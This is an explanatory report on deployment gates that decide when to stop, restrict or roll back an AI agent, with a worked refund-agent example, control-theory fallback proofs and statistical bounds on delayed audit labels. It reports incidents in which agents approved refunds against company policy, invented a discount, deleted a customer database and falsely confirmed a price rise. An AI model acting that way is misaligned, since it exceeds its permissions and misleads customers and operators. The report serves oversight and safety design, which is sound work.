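# When a deployment gate should stop an AI agent or restore its last validated policy

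## What a deployment gate does and what can go wrong with its evidence

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order, editing a file or sending a payment, and carries them out through software tools. A deployment gate is a mechanism outside the agent that determines whether a version of the agent should start, keep running, run with fewer powers, be replaced by another version, or stop. Software teams already use release gates for ordinary programs, but gates matter more for agents because the same agent can act differently on the same task twice and some of its actions are irreversible.

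When a running agent causes concern, the most obvious responses are to stop it or restore the last version that passed its tests. Whether either is a good idea depends on what went wrong and how much the people in charge can still find out.

### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent. The agent reads messages, looks up orders, answers questions about delivery, cancels orders that have not shipped, and issues refunds of up to $200 without asking anyone. The shop's terms allow one refund per order, within 30 days of delivery.

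Suja Viswesan, an IBM executive, described an agent like this that ignored its company's refund policy and approved refunds on its own, Digital Today reports. An agent can cost its company money even without a refund tool. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer 812.02 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot invented a retroactive bereavement discount, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

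The word "policy" has two meanings here. To an engineer, an agent's policy is everything that determines how it acts: the model, the prompt, the memory, the tools, the orchestration (the code that determines which step comes next) and the permissions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) lists nearly the same six parts in an agent's configuration. Changing any part creates a new policy, even if the change is one rewritten sentence in the prompt and the model stays the same. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* lists treating prompt edits as low-risk because no code changed among common mistakes.

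To a compliance officer, a policy is a requirement such as "no refunds after 30 days". *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) uses the word this way. In its design, an engine checks some policies once, when the organisation registers the agent, and the rest before each action. In this report, "rules" means an organisation's written requirements and "policy" means the agent's configuration. The two can stop matching. If the shop shortens its refund window to 14 days in March, the February version of the agent may break the new rules even if it passed every test. In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue for a separate layer that checks the agent's proposed actions against the rules. The shop could then often correct a narrow fault by patching that layer, without retraining or withdrawing the agent.

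Now suppose the team writes a new prompt to make refunds quicker. The new version is the candidate, and the version now serving customers is the incumbent. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines the gate between them as a function of a test suite's verdict (pass, fail or inconclusive) and a score for how much the tests covered. The gate deploys a candidate that passes with enough coverage, blocks one that fails, and sends the decision to a person if the verdict is inconclusive or the coverage is too low. Lonkar adds that the team must freeze the candidate before drawing the test cases, and that a high task score cannot make up for failing a mandatory check. The gate therefore blocks a candidate that settles more complaints but can pay out $5,000. A candidate that passes might next go through a canary, a trial on a small share of real traffic.

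After release, the shop needs to be able to return to its last safe policy, which is the most recent one that passed validation and that it can still restore. This need not be the previous version, which, as AWS points out, may have been released only an hour earlier without being proven reliable.

### What the gate has to go on

Telemetry is the stream of logs, traces and measurements from the running agent. For example, the telemetry in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) includes each step's action, duration, output length, any error or retry, and the text that the tool returned. The experiments also included a measure of how unlikely each word was under the model. Removing that measure did not change a failure detector's accuracy on the four collections of runs that included it. For the refund agent, then, the useful record is probably what the order system and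 the payment tool returned.

But a log showing that $80 left the account does not show whether the customer was owed $80. The gate also needs a label, which is a trusted judgement of whether the action was right. At the shop, two auditors label a sample of refunds. If they finish each label ten days after the refund, the label delay is ten days. If they then go on leave for three weeks, the delay for the labels they have finished is still ten days, but the label age, which is the time since the newest labelled refund took place, grows to 31 days.

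*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026), which studies prediction models rather than agents, separates the figures a gate tracks by the time they describe. If labels arrive after a delay of τ, any figure that needs them describes the system no later than t − τ, where t is the present. Any figure that needs only inputs or elapsed time describes the system at t. For example, the shop can see today that refunds have doubled since this morning, but it will take ten days to learn whether the customers deserved them.

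Ten days is generous for this field. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST. They found complaints that trusted labels come late, cost too much or never arrive. They also found that logs are hard to assemble when an AI system runs across many machines.

The last piece is the service-level objective (SLO), a numerical target for a service over a period. Guidance from Google presents the SLO as an advance agreement on what level of reliability is acceptable and what will happen if the service falls short. The shop might set one SLO that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days and another that 98% of audited refunds follow the rules. Each target implies an error budget, the amount of failure it permits. The shop learns about failed requests at once, but it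 learns about bad refunds only when the auditors report.

### Missing evidence and bad evidence

Four things can prompt the gate to act.

- Telemetry stops. The logging service crashes at two in the afternoon, and the agent goes on paying refunds that nobody can see.
- Labels grow old. The auditors are away, and meanwhile fraudsters may have found a new story to tell. Researchers call such a change in the inputs, or in the right answers, drift.
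- The agent breaches an SLO. Of last month's audited refunds, 95% followed the rules, against a target of 98%.
- The agent does something it must never do. It sends $5,000 to an account that does not match the order. The name for this is a critical policy event (here "policy" keeps its other sense), and one is enough, whatever the averages look like.

These four conditions differ in kind rather than severity. When telemetry stops or labels grow old, the agent may be working perfectly, but the shop no longer has grounds for saying so. An SLO breach or a critical policy event, by contrast, is evidence that something is wrong.

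*Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) describes a controller that makes this distinction. In its example, a database's main copy has failed, and the controller needs evidence that a standby copy is up to date before the standby takes over. If no report arrives, the controller treats this condition as unknown and requests telemetry. If a report shows the standby lagging, the condition is violated. If a report shows no lag, the condition holds, but the resulting approval lapses once the earliest report behind it expires. Old labels are a case of expiry because the shop's approval of its agent rested on audits, which go out of date.

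Why does the difference matter so much? Because a rollback is a poor answer to missing evidence. If the logging service is down, the restored policy will run just as unobserved as the one it replaced. If the labels are a month old, the labels for the earlier policy are probably older still. A rollback makes sense when there is reason to think that the running policy is worse than the earlier one, and silence is not much of a reason. (It can be some reason, since the fault that silenced the logs may have damaged the agent too.)

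A bad result shows that something is wrong, but the policy may not be the cause. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on testing agents, separates agent failures from failures of the scoring, the outside model provider and the infrastructure. All four can produce the same bad number. If the payment company has an outage, the shop will miss its target for successful requests, and restoring an earlier prompt won't help. Sadeghian and colleagues note that a detector that measures only the error rate may not distinguish a corrupted data feed from a real change in the world. Even a critical policy event may be a logging fault that recorded $50.00 as $5,000.

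### Six responses and what each leaves running

In rough order of severity, the gate can respond as follows.

1. Continue. The incumbent serves every customer, and releases go ahead.
2. Alert. The incumbent serves every customer, and a person receives a message. Sadeghian and colleagues give alerts a cost in their accounting, because staff time is not free, and have each alert start an extra round of monitoring.
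3. Hold. The incumbent serves every customer, but no candidate may replace it. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, sets out a hold in a template written for an imaginary game service: once the service overspends its four-week error budget, all releases wait except urgent and security fixes.
4. Restrict permissions. The agent still answers questions and looks up orders, but each refund waits for a member of staff.
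5. Roll back. An earlier policy serves every customer, with whatever powers it had.
6. Stop. No version of the agent runs. A fallback takes over, which here means staff or a web form.

This order reflects how much of the incumbent each response takes away, not how much harm it prevents. A restored policy can still pay refunds, so if refunds are the danger, restricting permissions may protect the shop better than rolling back. But permissions are part of the policy, so an agent without its refund tool is strictly speaking a new policy, perhaps one nobody has tested. It might keep promising refunds that it can no longer pay.

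The mild responses also have drawbacks. A hold leaves the agent that customers use unchanged, and the changes it blocks pile up. Google Cloud (2018) expects more failures than usual in the week after a Black Friday or New Year's freeze, as the backlog reaches users.

When a gate stops an agent, someone has to take over its work. Under a California law that takes effect in January 2027, a company with revenue above $500 million must connect a chatbot's customer to a human within 15 minutes or arrange to call back later, and each breach can cost the company up to $5,000, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A large shop that sends every refund to staff will need enough people to handle them. A stop can also leave work half done, such as a refund that the payment company has accepted but the order system has not yet recorded. A safe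 stop leaves unfinished work in an acceptable state.

Neither stopping the agent nor rolling back its policy gets the money back. More generally, Lonkar notes that restoring a configuration does not reverse actions in the outside world. Some actions can be reversed by other means. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's database in 2025, and saved checkpoints made it possible to recover the data. In the same article, Devvret Rishi of the data-security company Rubrik warns that bank transfers are much harder to undo.

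Companies do shut agents down or roll them back. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports that Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper, suspended its agent in 2026 after it wrongly confirmed to a customer that a subscription price would more than double. The confusion began with a typo in an email from the company, which restoring an earlier version of the agent would not have fixed. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports that 74% of more than 2,500 industry leaders surveyed said they had rolled back or shut down a customer-communications agent. Sinch, a vendor, commissioned the survey, and the figure combines rollbacks and shutdowns, the two responses that most need to be separated.

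### When the check itself is unavailable

If the service that checks refunds against the 30-day rule goes down, the shop can either let refunds through until it returns (failing open) or block them (failing closed). In a book chapter on resilient systems, Google illustrates the choice with an access list that fails to load. A system built for reliability assumes "allow all", while one built for security assumes "deny all". Google describes the two principles as clearly in conflict, and advises each organisation to decide on its minimum security first and then look for reliability within it.

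Neither failing open nor failing closed suits everything the refund agent does. If refunds fail open, anyone who can crash the checking service can collect money. If the whole agent fails closed, it won't tell customers where their parcels are, with no gain in safety. Blocking an action can also cause harm. If a customer whose card has been stolen writes in to cancel an order that ships in an hour, an agent that refuses all actions will let it ship. Each action needs its own default, which should depend on whether anyone can reverse the action and how much harm a delay would do.

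Published designs differ on what a gate should do when evidence is uncertain. In Malomgré and Simoens's example, the gate blocks an action if its safety score is too uncertain or if earlier audits covered too few cases of its kind. *AgentAssay* sends an inconclusive result to a person instead of blocking automatically. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a candidate can wait for a reviewer before release while the incumbent serves customers, but once the agent has proposed a refund, waiting is itself a decision about that customer. Google adds that whichever default the shop picks, automation must not cut off the tools that employees need for repairs.

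Many organisations have not settled any of this in advance. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in the NIST workshops complained it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly. A plan for the refund agent might start like this.

| Trigger | What the shop can say | Plausible first response |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry stops | Nothing about refunds since the logs ended | Alert; send refunds to staff; keep answering questions for a short, fixed time, then stop |
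| Labels grow old | Refunds followed the rules a month ago | Alert and hold; audit a fresh sample; lower the refund limit if the audit cannot happen soon |
| SLO breach | Too many failures, cause unknown | Hold; look for the cause; roll back if the failures began with the latest release |
| Critical policy event | The agent appears to have done a forbidden thing | Stop; pass open cases to staff; restore an earlier policy only after checking that it lacks the same fault |

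These entries are illustrative, and each is open to challenge from several kinds of evidence. Proofs from control theory can establish that switching to a fallback keeps a system within safe limits, provided the system matches the mathematical model. Statistical methods can bound how bad an agent might be when labels are few or old. Simulations can compare rules for choosing which earlier version to restore, but only under the modeller's assumptions about how the world works. Operating guides and laws record what organisations recommend or require, not whether it works. In fault-injection experiments, researchers break something on purpose and measure the effects. For instance, *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) measures the share of planted violations that a system blocked in time, the share of legitimate operations it wrongly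 acted against, and the delay. Replay and load experiments run the old and new versions on the same work, so they can test whether reverting improves results. Field and incident reports describe real agents, customers and money, but they can seldom show what would have happened if the operator had chosen differently.

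## Control theory: when switching to a fallback is provably safe

The best evidence that switching to a fallback works would be a proof, and control engineers have such proofs for some machines. Their setup is much like the shop's, with a program that nobody has fully verified in control and a simpler one on standby. They calculate how late the simpler program can take over and still avoid an accident.

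### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) begins with factory managers who are afraid to upgrade their control software. In one anecdote, a research department found a way to raise a plant's yield, but the line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had halted the process and the technician who wrote the code had left. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. This doesn't protect against design errors, since every copy has them. It also makes upgrades awkward. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones, and if they upgrade a majority, one bug can bring down the system.

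Sha and colleagues' Simplex architecture pairs two different controllers. A complex, high-performance but unverified controller runs the machine, while a simple, verified one stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the complex one can cause an accident. The two controllers can produce different outputs as long as both meet the safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare them to an airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks, which are far inferior to the cabin but keep the passengers alive. The requirements cover only externally observable behaviour, so the complex controller could in principle be a neural network that nobody understands.

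In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the Simplex architecture to a semiconductor manufacturing process, aiming to upgrade its controller while the process ran. Crenshaw (2008), summarising Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, treats Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

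The version closest to a rollback is in Kloos and Majumdar's *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*. A supervisor returns to the old controller whenever the new one might break a safety condition, though this may reduce performance. The return is justified because the old controller ensures correct behaviour, not because it is older or ran without complaints last week.

### The recoverable set and the switching condition

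Sha and colleagues sort a machine's states into three classes. Mishap states involve damage or injury, operational states are those the application needs in order to work, and hazardous states are everything else. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state.

When to switch depends on more than distance from danger. A car ten metres from a cliff can stop in time at walking pace but not at 100 kilometres an hour. Let S be the set of states without a mishap. The recoverable set R contains every state in S from which the fallback would keep the system in S from then on, under any disturbance the model allows. R depends on both the fallback and the machine, so better brakes, for example, make it larger. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues find such a region with barrier certificates, which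 are functions of the state that prove the system cannot cross from one region into another.

Suppose the decision module checks the state every T minutes and switching takes s minutes. At each check, the module lets the complex controller continue only if every state the system could reach within the next T + s minutes lies in R. Otherwise, it starts switching immediately.

This condition is enough to guarantee safety. Suppose it holds at one check and fails at the next, T minutes later. The module then starts to switch, and the fallback takes control s minutes after that, or T + s minutes after the earlier check. Because the condition held at the earlier check, the system is still in R when the fallback takes over, so the fallback can keep it safe. The same argument applies to every pair of consecutive checks, provided the system passed the first check.

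T + s must include every source of delay, because even a perfect fallback is no use if it starts too late. If each reading is two minutes old when it arrives, those two minutes count. Tabatabaeipour and Blanke, in *Calculation of Critical Fault Recovery Time for Nonlinear Systems*, describe the time needed to detect, isolate and recover from a fault as a critical factor in a system's safety.

### A spending limit

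Suppose the shop has a second agent that buys advertising and may spend $10,000 in total. The payment service, which the agent cannot alter, caps the agent's spending at $50 a minute. The gate reads the recorded total every 5 minutes, and cutting off the agent's access takes 1 minute. The recorded total may not yet include up to $200 that the agent has committed. The fallback is to buy nothing.

The mishap here is spending more than $10,000. Because the fallback spends nothing, every state in which the agent has committed $10,000 or less is recoverable. If the gate reads a total of x and lets the agent continue, the most the agent can have committed by the time a later switch takes effect is

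x + 200 + 50 × (5 + 1) = x + 500.

The gate must therefore act by $9,500. If it waited for a reading of $9,900, the agent could overshoot by $400.

With a gap of T minutes between readings, the gate must act by 9,750 − 50T dollars.

| Minutes between readings | Gate must act by |
|---|---|
| 1 | $9,700 |
| 5 | $9,500 |
| 15 | $9,000 |
| 30 | $8,250 |
| 60 | $6,750 |
| 195 | $0 |

With readings more than 195 minutes apart, the gate could not let the agent start at all.

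The same arithmetic applies when telemetry stops without warning. If the last reading was x dollars, the gate can wait (9,750 − x) / 50 minutes from that reading before it has to switch. That is 75 minutes after a reading of $6,000 and 15 minutes after a reading of $9,000. Lost telemetry therefore does not always require an immediate stop, and the gate can time the switch using only the last reading and a clock.

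The shop's proof that stopping the agent works depends on two conditions. Something outside the agent must enforce the $50 cap, because the calculation would not hold if the cap were only a sentence in the agent's prompt. The fallback must also spend nothing. Rolling back to an earlier version of the agent at $9,500 would only postpone the problem, since that version could also spend $50 a minute.

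A cautious gate that acts at $9,500 may leave $500 of the budget unused. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* describes the same tradeoff in control systems, where the supervisor must keep the system out of unsafe states but should also use the complex controller as much as possible. More frequent readings make it easier to meet both goals.

### Safe policy improvement

The Simplex argument shows that no mishap can occur at any moment. Many of a gate's decisions instead concern average performance, such as whether a candidate handles complaints at least as well as the incumbent. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from rewards, call this problem safe policy improvement. Their rule is to accept a new policy only if the data show that it is no worse than a baseline.

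In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh divide the recorded runs into two parts. Their algorithm uses one part to choose a candidate and the other to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average reward. It accepts the candidate only if the bound clears a level that the user has set, which could be the baseline's own average. Otherwise it returns no solution, and the baseline stays. The user also picks an error rate δ, and the chance of accepting a policy that falls below the level is at most δ. (Some of the bounds they use make this guarantee exact, and others make it approximate.)

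The candidate has never run, so the algorithm must estimate its reward from runs of other policies. It weights each recorded run by how much more likely the candidate would have been to take the same actions. These weights can become very large. If the candidate is three times as likely to take each of ten recorded steps, the run's weight is 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, and a few such runs dominate the estimate. A long agent run can have far more than ten steps.

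The algorithm in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) counts how often the data contain each action in each state. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. Elsewhere, it can depart from the baseline. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by no more than a certain margin. The leading term of that margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data. The theorem assumes a finite set of states and actions that recur often enough to count, and customers' messages fit that assumption poorly.

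Thomas and colleagues later developed a broader approach, the Seldonian framework. Qin, Luan and colleagues note in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) that the framework enforces safety constraints while a policy improves, without making them part of the learning objective.

This work makes a good case for a deployment gate to keep the incumbent when the evidence for a candidate is thin. It gives much less support to a rollback, because the earlier policy would then have to pass the test against the running incumbent, using data that reflect present conditions. Its old record may not qualify if customers or fraudsters have changed their habits. Guarantees about averages can also hide serious failures. A candidate that saves $20 on each of a thousand orders but once sends $5,000 to a stranger is still $15,000 better than the baseline.

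### A theorem about eventually reaching the goal

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, prove that a system will eventually reach its goal even if an unreliable policy sometimes controls it. They assume that engineers already have a fallback policy that reaches the goal, perhaps slowly or wastefully. They add a base policy trained for high reward and a critic, a learned estimate of the reward the base policy will collect from a given state.

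The algorithm works like this.

1. At the start, store the critic's value for the initial state as a benchmark.
2. At each step, check whether the system is in a region reserved for the fallback (by default, the goal itself). If it is, the fallback acts.
3. Otherwise, compare the critic's current value with the benchmark. If it is higher by at least a fixed amount ν, the base policy acts, and the current value becomes the new benchmark.
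4. If the critic's value has not risen enough, the base policy still acts with probability ρ, and the fallback acts the rest of the time. The benchmark stays as it was. The probability ρ can start as high as 1, but it must then shrink fast enough that its sum over all steps is finite.

The main theorem assumes that the critic's value never exceeds some finite ceiling, which engineers can guarantee by clipping the value. It also assumes that, from every starting state, the fallback brings the system's distance from the goal to zero in the long run with probability at least 1 − ε. Under these assumptions, the combined policy does the same, with the same ε.

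In outline, each time the base policy acts under step 3, the benchmark rises by at least ν. The critic's value has an upper limit, so this can happen only a finite number of times. The random choices in step 4 also stop eventually, because their probabilities have a finite sum. From then on only the fallback acts, and by assumption it can reach the goal from whatever state the base policy has left the system in.

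The theorem holds however bad the base policy is, but it requires a fallback that works from every state. In Simplex terms, the recoverable set must be the entire state space. Few agents with a payment tool meet this condition, because once the advertising agent has spent $10,001, no fallback can bring it back under its limit.

"Eventually" can also mean a long time. In the pendulum task that Malaniya and colleagues simulate, ν is about 0.0155, the ceiling is 0 and a trial lasts 200 steps. If the critic started at −300, it could pass the test in step 3 more than 19,000 times before reaching the ceiling, so the limit alone would not stop the base policy from acting throughout the trial. A second theorem, with stronger assumptions, gives a loose bound over a finite time. If Δ is the bound on the expected distance from the goal, the chance of straying further than R from the goal during T steps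 is at most (T + 1)Δ / R. For this bound to be 5% over 200 steps, R has to be 4,020 times Δ.

The simulations went better than these bounds suggest, at least when the base policy was good. On the pendulum, a well-trained base policy reached the goal in 77 of 100 trials. With a cautious setting, the wrapper reached it in all 100, with an average return of −203, compared with −373 for the fallback alone and −341 for the base policy alone. With a badly trained base policy and a more permissive setting, the wrapper reached the goal in only 72% of trials, because time ran out before the fallback could get there.

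In an underwater-vehicle task with a poor base policy, the cautious setting again reached the goal every time, but its average return was −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback alone. Reaching the goal does not guarantee avoiding harm on the way. Malaniya and colleagues state that their method neither detects nor prevents constraint violations.

### How much of this applies to language-model agents

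Sha and colleagues assume that engineers can observe and control the state of the plant. That is reasonable for the advertising budget, where the relevant state is a single number. For the refund agent, the state includes what it has promised customers and what they now believe. Nobody has a way to measure how close a conversation is to a bad promise, or a model that bounds the effects of the agent's next message. Engineers need both to calculate a recoverable set.

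The fallback is also a problem because the last validated policy is usually the same kind of system as the one it replaces, with a different prompt or an older model. It has passed tests, but nobody has proved anything about its behavior. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement that engineers verify the fallback in advance and relies on checks while the system runs. Similarly, before an agent takes a risky action, a separate program could confirm that a specific sequence of steps would still undo it. This only works where the program can predict what those steps will do. It can predict that restoring a saved copy will undo a file deletion, but not whether a follow-up message will repair the harm from a clumsy apology to an angry customer.

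A proof that a fallback is safe can stop applying when the system changes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha write in *RSimplex* that the original architecture may not work after a physical fault changes how the machine behaves, because the fallback was designed for the machine before the fault. The shop's February agent has a similar problem once the refund window changes in March.

For agents, engineers can mostly prove that a check takes place. Qin and colleagues describe a layer between an agent and a robot, and prove that no request can reach the robot without passing through the layer's checks. This is useful, but it doesn't make the checks correct. In 1,000 simulated trials, 17 of 507 unauthorised actions got through. The layer also detected only 61% of the violations that arose while the robot was already moving, whereas a Simplex decision module has to detect every approach to the edge of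 the recoverable set.

The switching condition still applies wherever the harm can be counted and a mechanism outside the agent limits how fast it can grow, as with money spent, emails sent or records deleted. The shop could prove that its advertising agent will stay within budget, but almost nothing about whether the advertisements are true.

### When stopping is itself unsafe

Stopping was the ideal fallback in the spending example, but it has no special status in control theory generally. "Do nothing" is another controller with its own recoverable set, and a car in a fast lane or an aircraft in flight may be outside that set.

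In Qin and colleagues' design, the robot halts if the layer that checks its actions crashes. They warn that this conservative choice could cause failures in time-critical operations. They also note that many physical tasks cannot pause safely unless the system preserves its state. They tested the design only in simulation.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a way around the problem for robots that take their plans from a language model. An operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects and places, and a gate rejects everything else. If a signature is invalid, the state information is stale or the checker fails, the gate blocks ordinary actions. But a small set of emergency actions is authorised in advance: stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position, or call a person. A separate policy sets narrow conditions on when the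 robot may use them.

The refund agent could have a similar list, which might include passing a conversation to staff and cancelling an unshipped order when a customer reports a stolen card. While the service that checks refunds was down, the agent could still take both actions but could not pay out money.

Emergency actions need carefully written conditions. Chepuri and Srivastava meant their robot to return to base only when a trusted reading showed a low battery, but in an early test they had left that condition out of the policy, so the gate let the robot return without it. Once they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. An attacker can also exploit a stop that is too easy to trigger, by feeding the robot false warnings so that it never finishes its work. In Chepuri and Srivastava's main experiments, language models produced 109 unauthorised actions under attack, and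 the gate rejected all of them. That is encouraging evidence about the gate's ordinary decisions, but it doesn't show whether the emergency list keeps anyone safe during an outage.

### Letting the agent choose the fallback

In the methods described so far, something outside the agent decides when to switch. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) train the model to decide for itself. The model receives a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for an error, and a value c in between for a fallback, such as admitting that it does not know. A model that maximised this reward would attempt a task only if its chance of success were above c.

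Standard training methods often fail to produce that behaviour. In a maze with an easy safe square, setting c at 0.3 or more taught the program to go to the safe square every time and give up on the maze. At 0.1 it hardly ever used the safe square. Arora and colleagues trace the collapse to the training signal, which fades as one outcome becomes nearly certain. A program that always falls back gets almost no push to try again. Their remedy is to maximise

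(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)),

which keeps up the pressure to succeed even when success has become rare.

On AIME, a set of competition math problems, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. This is a large improvement for anyone affected by the errors, but the figures also imply that the model succeeded at most 17.8% of the time, declined to answer at least 73% of the time, and was wrong in at least a third of the answers it gave. A refund agent with these rates would leave most cases to staff, who would still find many mistakes in the rest.

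Saying "I don't know" to a mathematics problem is also about as safe as a fallback can be. Arora and colleagues suggest that other fallbacks could include restoring a database or handing the task to another model, and those can themselves go wrong. The model's caution also depends on the policy that a gate is supposed to check. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers set the level of caution with a sentence at the end of each problem, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." A careless edit to a prompt could remove that sentence, and the agent would go back to guessing when the shop was counting on it to stop.

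## Statistics: what old, few or missing labels allow a gate to conclude

A program can count the dollars an agent has spent, but an auditor has to judge whether a customer deserved a refund, and the shop's auditors can check only a sample. The gate must use the checked refunds to estimate how many of the others were deserved, which statistical methods do well if there are enough labels. It must also use last week's refunds to assess today's, which requires an assumption about how fast things change.

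### From an observed rate to an upper bound

Suppose the shop will tolerate wrong decisions on at most 5% of refunds. Auditors check 50 refunds chosen at random and find one mistake, a failure rate of 2%. This is weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, 28% of such samples would contain one mistake or none. Even if it were 8%, about one sample in 12 would.

The gate should therefore compare the limit with an upper confidence bound, a figure calculated so that the true rate exceeds it with probability at most δ. A simple version comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, mention as one way to bound a model's error before deployment. With n random labels and an observed failure rate p, the bound is

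p + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The table sets δ at 5% and keeps the observed rate at 2%.

| Labels | Failures found | Hoeffding bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| 500 | 10 | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 4.7% | 2.6% |

On the Hoeffding bound, the gate cannot certify the agent with 200 labels but can with 2,000. The switch comes at 1,665.

The last column uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which *AgentAssay* uses as the basis for its formal proofs. It works from exact binomial probabilities and would barely let the gate certify on 200 labels. Hoeffding's formula is looser because it assumes only that each loss lies between 0 and 1, so it also covers partial errors, such as overpaying a customer by a fifth. The shop should choose its formula before it sees the data, so that it can't pick whichever one passes. The examples below use Hoeffding's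 formula unless noted, because the main published controller builds on it.

### How long a certificate lasts

Neither column accounts for time. The 2,000 labels show that the failure rate was probably below 4.74% when the agent made those refunds. The shop has to assume a limit on drift to conclude anything about today's rate.

Suppose the rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points a day. The certificate has 0.26 points to spare, so it lapses after about 2.6 days. In general, with a maximum daily rise g and labels that are a days old, the gate may stay open only while

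p + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) + g × a ≤ the limit.

The shop's auditors take ten days to finish a label, so drift could have added a percentage point before the results arrive. The bound would then be 5.7%, and the certificate would have lapsed before anyone could use it. The shop would need 3,745 labels to certify the agent even on the day they arrive. With the exact bound, a certificate based on 2,000 labels would last 24 days, including 14 after the labels arrive.

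This assumes that all the refunds happened on one day. If they are spread out, the relevant age is the average age of the labels, because today's rate can exceed the rate on any past day by at most g times the number of days since then. A sample spread evenly over the past four weeks has an average age of 14 days, even if its newest label is from this morning.

The figure of 0.1 points is only an illustration, and a real shop would have to justify its own. It could look at how fast its audited failure rate has changed in the past, but that record covers only the kinds of fraud it has already seen. A low limit is hard to defend unless the shop has pinned the model version and outsiders gain little by fooling the agent. *AgentAssay* opens with a support agent whose accuracy in routing tickets falls from 93% on Monday to 71% on Wednesday, an average of 11 points a day, because the provider changed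 the underlying model without notice.

### Which labels arrive first

The formulas also require a random sample, and the labels that have arrived are often not one. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that the true label for a card transaction arrives only days or weeks later, when customers report charges they did not make. The shop's problem with complaints is worse, because customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refused will write in within hours, while those it wrongly paid have good reason to keep quiet.

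A random audit can go wrong in the same way if hard cases take longer to review. Say the auditors draw 1,800 simple refunds and 200 disputed ones. They finish the simple ones in a week and find 18 mistakes, or 1%. The upper bound on the failure rate from those labels is 3.9%, and the gate opens. Two weeks later they finish the disputed cases and find mistakes in half of them, which brings the failure rate for the whole sample to 5.9%.

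A cautious gate would count every unfinished label as a failure. After the first week, its observed rate would be 10.9%, so it would stay closed. This can block an agent merely because its auditors are slow, but it removes the bias.

### Checking every day

The 5% chance of error applies to one calculation, and a gate that repeats the calculation every day adds another chance of error each time. If 20 daily checks used fresh labels and each carried a full 5% risk, the chance of at least one error would be 64%. A team that keeps adding labels until the bound falls below the limit has the same problem, because it stops when the bound is most likely to be low by chance.

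An anytime-valid bound holds at every check simultaneously, so the gate can check as often as needed and stop at any time. One way to build such a bound is to divide the 5% error chance across days. Day t gets 6 × 0.05 / (π²t²), which is 3.0% on the first day, 0.8% on the second and 0.3% on the third. The total never exceeds 5%, however long the agent runs.

This widens the bounds. With 2,000 fresh labels a day and an observed rate of 2%, the bound is 4.96% on day 1, 5.5% on day 2 and 7.1% on day 30. An agent that the gate certified on day 1 would lose its certificate on day 2 without getting worse.

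Confidence sequences are tighter constructions, though they still give wider intervals than a single check would need. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes how Podkopaev and Ramdas used them to monitor a deployed model's error, with a guarantee that holds under arbitrary stopping and restarting. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on monitoring loan-risk models, lists earlier uses of such methods to track calibration, fairness and the quality of forecasts.

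### Drift2Act

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete controller, Drift2Act, from an anytime-valid bound. Drift2Act supervises classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, rather than agents. At each step it does the following:

1. It compares recent inputs with a reference set and looks for changes in the model's internal representations, its uncertainty and, where labels exist, its calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy). From these it estimates the probability of four conditions: no drift, a change in the inputs, a change in the right answers, or a change confined to one subgroup.
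2. It decides how many labels to request. The number is 8 in quiet periods, 32 when a monitor is high or the bound is within two points of the limit, and 64 when the bound is over the limit.
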